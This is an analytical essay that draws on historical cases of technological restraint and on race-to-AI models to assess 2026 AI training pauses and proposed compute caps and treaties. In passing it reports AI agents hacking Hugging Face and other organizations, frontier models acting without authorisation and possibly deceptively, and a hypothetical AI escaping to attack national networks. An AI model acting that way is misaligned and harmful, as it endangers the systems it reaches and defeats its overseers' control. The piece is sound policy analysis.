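A small number of participants doesn't explain much on its own either. Only two countries were in a position to build a hydrogen bomb in 1950, and both later built one, while the biologists who paused their work were far more numerous. Having few participants probably makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but the French nuclear tests that began in 1960 gave the Soviet Union an excuse to leave a testing pause that France had never joined.

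Poor profit prospects helped stop Boeing's supersonic airliner. The company would not fund the plane on its own, so the project ended when government funding stopped. The hydrogen bomb had no commercial use, as the advisers who recommended against developing it pointed out, but the government built it anyway. Drug companies obey the FDA even though a successful drug can earn them billions. A weak commercial case therefore makes a civilian project easier to stop, but governments may pay almost anything for a weapon they think a rival will get.

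Two of the most durable refusals came from outside bodies, Congress and the FDA, but an outside veto works only if the people who hold it want to use it. Before Congress rejected an airliner, it had pushed Truman toward the hydrogen bomb because its members feared falling behind more than they feared the weapon. An FDA reviewer has nearly the opposite incentive. Thiokol was formally outside NASA and had a veto for one night, but NASA was also its customer. The naval treaty and the biologists' pause achieved restraint without an outside veto.

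Visible disasters led to the FDA's powers and the public demand for a test ban. But a disaster isn't necessary, since the naval treaty, the supersonic decision and the biologists' pause all came before the disaster people feared. The effects of a disaster also don't always last. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and gave safety staff more authority. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after managers again failed to act on engineers' concerns about damage.

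AI Impacts observes that opponents of a technology still cite disasters decades later, but that the lesson the public draws from them is hard to control. Many people took Chernobyl as a reason not to have nuclear reactors at all, though it was a good argument for building safer ones.

If these cases have anything in common, it is that the outcome depended on who had to act next. The airliner needed another appropriation and a drug needs another approval, so officials could stop either project by doing nothing. No treaty protected the nuclear test pause, so Khrushchev could simply end it. The Challenger engineers lost the argument once they had to prove that a launch was dangerous. The hydrogen bomb fits less well, because it needed Truman's approval and got it in minutes. Requiring approval evidently doesn't help a project's opponents if the person deciding is more afraid of refusing than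 of approving.

The longer-lasting stops also left the people involved with other work to do. Navies built cruisers and carriers, weapons laboratories tested underground, and biologists worked with weakened bacteria. These alternatives made the limits easier to accept, but they are also why the arms races continued. Reinforcement learning could similarly give AI developers a way around a limit on pretraining.

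### How far seven cases can go

Seven cases can refute a claim that something always or never happens, but they can't show how often stops succeed. Congress gave up a valuable technology in 1971 while rivals continued, which is good evidence against the idea that nobody ever does. Five explanations that can each be present or absent produce 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

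The cases are also all famous and well documented, and all involved the United States, so they aren't a random sample. They overlap, because the hydrogen bomb decision led to some of the tests that people later wanted to ban. Other cases, such as Soviet biological weapons or land mines, might have given a different impression.

Larger collections of cases help somewhat. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has assembled a preliminary list of about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation. His Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* mentions between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. It also mentions Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, which was never built, and a US government program to build "machines that think", which ended in the early 1990s.

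Maas thinks historians often misread cases where a state abandoned a powerful weapon. People tend to conclude that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. In some cases he found, officials seem to have been worried about risks, treaties or public opinion. In others, they thought the technology was useless, ran out of money or lost a bureaucratic fight.

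His list has doubtful entries too. It includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but many historians think the government restricted guns without ever banning them. Even so, the list has 160 entries, and a great many would have to be wrong for it to contain no good examples.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by other researchers at AI Impacts, uses a narrower definition. It looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Several of the seven cases would be doubtful under this definition. The naval powers were largely saving their own money, and many members of Congress thought the airliner was a waste of money. The biologists fit better, although some also worried about infecting themselves.

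The project's three completed studies cover nuclear power, challenge trials and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). AI Impacts says its main reason for doubt is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value. Society might gain trillions from a cooler climate without any company being able to charge for it. AI developers can charge customers every month, so the temptation to proceed is probably stronger than in any of the three cases.

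### Where AI differs

Maas lists three conditions that seem to have helped people hold back in the past. The technology took a long time to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way. A single institution controlled it. The public disliked it. He wrote in 2022 that AI mostly lacked these conditions. It now lacks the first two even more clearly, because several closely matched companies sell each generation of models while they work on the next. Public dislike of AI has grown, judging by the opposition to data centers.

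Scientific disapproval may also be less effective now. AI Impacts thinks climate researchers were able to keep geoengineering off the agenda for years because their community was small and a few prestigious people influenced it. The editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. When Berg wrote to his field, most of the important people in it knew one another. There are far more AI researchers, and many work for companies that would lose money if the research stopped.

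Blocking the use of a technology has sometimes slowed its development too. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies learned from building more of them. From about 1970, public opposition and regulation slowed construction, which also slowed the learning that had cut costs. A ban on releasing AI models would slow their development much less, because developers also learn from using them internally.

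AI training is also harder to identify from outside than a half-built reactor or battleship, because a data center training a model may look much like one updating a search engine. The naval powers had years to notice a new battleship, whereas a training run may last three months. However, a paused run is much easier to restart than a scrapped fleet is to rebuild.

The most worrying difference is how much failure people can tolerate. AI Impacts points out that most older risks grew with the amount of technology in use, so two nuclear plants posed roughly twice the risk of one. Countries could therefore do a lot of good by blocking most plants. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, restraint as effective as it was for nuclear power would still be inadequate. The FDA's record also looks less reassuring by this standard, because the agency can approve a bad drug, learn from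 the injuries and withdraw it.

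## Whether one company's stop matters when rivals continue

A company that stops work on a dangerous AI model may achieve little if a more careless rival finishes something similar a few months later, because the company will suffer any resulting disaster along with everyone else. Congress, by contrast, could cancel the American supersonic airliner and leave the market to Concorde because the worst it risked was losing an industry.

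### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of disaster.

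A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds and so has no reason to skimp on safety, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. If µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities and win mainly by taking risks, while if µ is large, the most capable team usually wins.

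In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster in a few cases.

| Case | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
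|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity predictably make these races more dangerous, but the effect of information is less obvious. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.25 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 percent risk of disaster.

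This result counts against having companies publish how capable their models are, as OpenAI did with its pretraining losses. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and real companies could hardly agree on a limit that nobody measures. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

In the model, teams race to a single finish line, only one can win, and none can drop out. The teams also agree about how dangerous carelessness is, unlike AI companies.

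Later work changed some of this. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modeled developers who repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work and imitate whoever is doing well. They found that if one developer can achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, at a cost to society. If the race is long, compulsory precautions can, under some conditions, do more harm than good because they discourage risks worth taking. The race argument is therefore strongest for people who think supremacy is close.

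### When slowing down reduces the risk

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what a company should ask before it slows down. Suppose a careful developer has a 70 percent chance of building powerful AI first, and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. Slowing down would cut that risk to 5 percent, but it would also reduce the developer's chance of being first to 40 percent. If the developer isn't first, its only rival will be.

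If the careful developer continues at full speed, the total risk is 14 percent (70 percent of 20 percent) plus 30 percent of the rival's risk. If it slows down, the total is 2 percent plus 60 percent of the rival's risk.

| Rival's chance of disaster | Total risk at full speed | Total risk after slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 14% |
| 40% | 26% | 26% |
| 60% | 32% | 38% |

Slowing down reduces the total risk only if the rival's chance of disaster is below 40 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the size of the lead, because a developer far ahead can slow down and probably still arrive first.

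| Careful developer's chance of arriving first after slowing | Slowing reduces total risk if the rival's chance of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | Any level |
| 50% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% (it stops for good) | 20% |

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay used similar figures to explain why the company won't stop alone. He suggested that Anthropic might see an 80 percent chance of things going well if it moves quickly and only 60 percent if somebody else does. With those figures, a permanent stop in this example would raise the total risk from 26 to 40 percent. Slowing down would leave the risk unchanged at 26 percent, so a company with these beliefs would reject a permanent stop but could still consider slowing down.

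If the rival slows down too, the result is much better. Suppose both developers keep their original chances of arriving first, and the rival's risk falls from 60 percent to 30. The total risk then drops from 32 percent to 12.5.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and the people estimating them are not neutral. The head of each company probably believes that their own company is the careful one. Two companies that distrust each other could both use this example to justify continuing at full speed.

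### Six weeks and the size of the lead

Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over another US company. It is about 23 percent of a six-month lead over China and 12 percent of a twelve-month lead. These leads are based on Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might use six months of that time to make its AI safer, and that export controls could create the lead. He admitted that the plan might be futile. With a six-month lead, the same share would be only about six weeks, and the safety research presumably wouldn't go four times faster.

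The length of the pretraining delay may also overstate what Anthropic gave up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. By that estimate, the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

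Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research might matter more. If the company kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the same forecasting model predicts that the wait would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

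If the estimate of a few days is about right, the November delay was much less of a sacrifice than it seemed, and rivals gained little from it. It also did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Its main benefit would then be the security and alignment work that Anthropic did during the six weeks.

### Pacing, pausing, halting or continuing

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Researchers can now study these behaviours directly, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

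In September he worried that, within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He still opposes a pause, mainly because he fears it would leave AI to authoritarian states.

Amodei thinks one company can influence the others through what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He concedes that the method works better for a leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

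Mowshowitz objects that rivals copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are inadequate. Timing is another problem, because Amodei wants an extra year or two and the US lead over China seldom exceeds one. To get that time without losing the lead, he needs either China's cooperation or export controls that greatly slow China down.

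AI Futures Project also sees a shortage of time but reaches a different conclusion. According to Lifland, making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than any American lead. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

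A pause would use up some of the US lead before China had promised anything. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing US companies also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and fewer good ideas to steal. This reply is fairly good for a pause of a few months, but it gets weaker as Chinese developers catch up, because they then have less to gain from copying.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids large training runs and some kinds of research until it is safe to continue. In the worked example, the researchers' view amounts to something like a 95 percent chance of disaster whichever developer arrives first, so only a stop by everyone can reduce the risk.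 Neither government would need to trust the other's good intentions, since neither would gain anything by winning.

That argument depends on both governments accepting the 95 percent estimate. An official who thinks the figure is 5 percent has good reason to keep racing, and the evidence so far is consistent with either.

Other people fear losing the race more than they fear an accident. In an essay on two possible versions of 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules that govern AI. The best case for continuing is that an authoritarian government with the most capable AI might stay in power permanently. In the race model, such a fear counts as high enmity, which can make a substantial risk of disaster worth taking. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He told ChinaTalk it was "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States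 if the US slowed itself down.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts that its models may lag until then. Meanwhile, it can compete in applications such as advanced manufacturing, where it is already strong. If so, a modest American slowdown wouldn't decide the race, but a stop of several years still might, because it could give China time to catch up.

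A blunter objection is that nobody will slow down, whatever the arguments. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said Elon Musk would never agree to one. Two leading companies have since paused some of their training, so the prediction was too strong, though Musk's company isn't known to be one of them.

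### Rules that would bind everyone

A company that wants to slow down without falling behind needs its rivals to accept the same limit. The main proposals limit different things.

| Proposal | Limit | Who checks | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for customers | 70% of compute must serve outside customers | Auditors inside each company | Training on data from customers |
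| Minimum share for published safety work | 25% of compute | The same auditors | Presenting other research as safety work |
| Monthly risk limit | For example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe | Independent risk assessors | Pressure on the assessors |
| Compute caps | A maximum for training and for running a model | Records of chips, and limits built into them | Better algorithms |
| Treaty | A ban on large training runs in every member country | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Hidden data centers |

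The first two limits come from AI Futures Project and would leave 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. Companies could still earn money by serving customers, but they would have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from elsewhere, since either would let them continue their research through somebody else.

Anthropic would have to make a drastic change, raising the share of its computing budget that serves customers from about a fifth to 70 percent and finding enough customers to use the added capacity.

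Because safety research is hard to separate from other research, the group would have companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent of compute. A company that used this compute for ordinary research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it if that worked.

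The monthly limit would set a numerical threshold for the outside risk assessments that AI Futures Project prefers to fixed delays. A limit of 1 percent a month is far from cautious, since three companies that each ran that risk for 18 months would together have about a 42 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The group chose the figure to illustrate what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, in a case where racing at full speed carried a 75 percent risk. The figure is probably the group's best argument for a deal with China.

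In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes simpler limits that don't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is dangerous. He would bar anyone from using more than 10^27 operations to train a model or more than 10^20 operations a second to run one. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a million chips would reach the training cap in about 29 days. The second limit, roughly the full speed of 100,000 chips, would restrict how fast a finished system could run.

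Lifland also favors caps over Amodei's plan to block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities, but he would cap the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of measuring risk is too immature for Amodei's plan, although he agrees that governments should be able to block a dangerous model.

OpenAI's proposal is vaguer than any of these. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change as confidence in safety grew. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI wants common standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But OpenAI didn't explain who would enforce them or mention a role for government.

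A treaty would have to cover countries that don't trust one another. Quartz quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues during a pause could take the lead. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips as well as look for training runs. They could compare factory records with the chips they found in registered data centers, and if many were missing, they would have reason to look for a hidden data center. This would work much better for new chips than for the millions already sold.

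### What the United States and China have agreed

When President Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded the hotline but also wants the United States to keep its export controls. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

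Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Such an agreement would be broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

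None of this limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centers. A hotline could still help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, because each government might otherwise blame the other. But it would do little to reassure a company that its Chinese competitors had stopped.

### Did one pause lead to another?

The worked example holds the rival's behaviour fixed, so it is too pessimistic if one company's pause makes others more likely to pause. The events of 2026 seem at first to support that possibility.

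| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week pause in some training, and AI employees publish their open letter |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the pause |
| About September 1 | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
| September 11 | News reports say Altman has discussed a joint pause with rivals |
| September 12 | News reports cover Amodei's first essay on pacing |
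| Late September | OpenAI pauses again after another incident |
| November 30 | Amodei announces the pretraining delay, and OpenAI calls for limits hours later |

Anthropic announced its first pause about two weeks after OpenAI announced its own. But Anthropic's pause had already lasted several weeks by then, so the company must have stopped around the first half of August, probably before OpenAI said anything in public. Anthropic's executives could have heard about OpenAI's pause privately, but there is no evidence of that.

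The two companies also had the same reasons to stop. Models from both had broken into other organizations' systems. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, adds that in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized and possibly deceptive behaviour by the newest models from both. The companies probably stopped so close together because they were responding to the same events, not because one was following the other.

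The open letter is another possible cause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, suggesting that the pauses were a success for the letter. But OpenAI's pause began in the same week as the letter and followed the attack on Hugging Face. Slowing down was also already under discussion. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman spoke about the need for it the day after the letter came out.

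Altman's interest in a joint pause predates Amodei's essay. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he raised the idea at a company meeting, and that OpenAI was then so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company with that problem has a profitable use for any chips it takes off training. By September 14, two days after the first reports of Amodei's essay, Altman was publicly supporting pacing and accepting that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

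Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a pause influenced by a rival's, because no incident prompted it and OpenAI had already shown that a company could pause and recover. Still, Amodei attributes the delay to Anthropic's own standards. OpenAI responded that day with an essay about limits that cited its September pause but announced no new one.

There is better evidence that other safety practices spread between companies. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement two months later. Because the arrangement is unusual, a shared emergency is less likely to explain why both companies adopted it, though both were under the same political pressure.

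To show that one pause caused another, researchers would need to know when each company made its decision and what its executives knew about their rivals at the time. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to find out. It would also help to find a company that paused soon after a competitor did, without a recent incident of its own. There is no public record of Google, Meta or xAI pausing frontier training for safety reasons between August and November 2026, although all three knew that OpenAI and Anthropic had.
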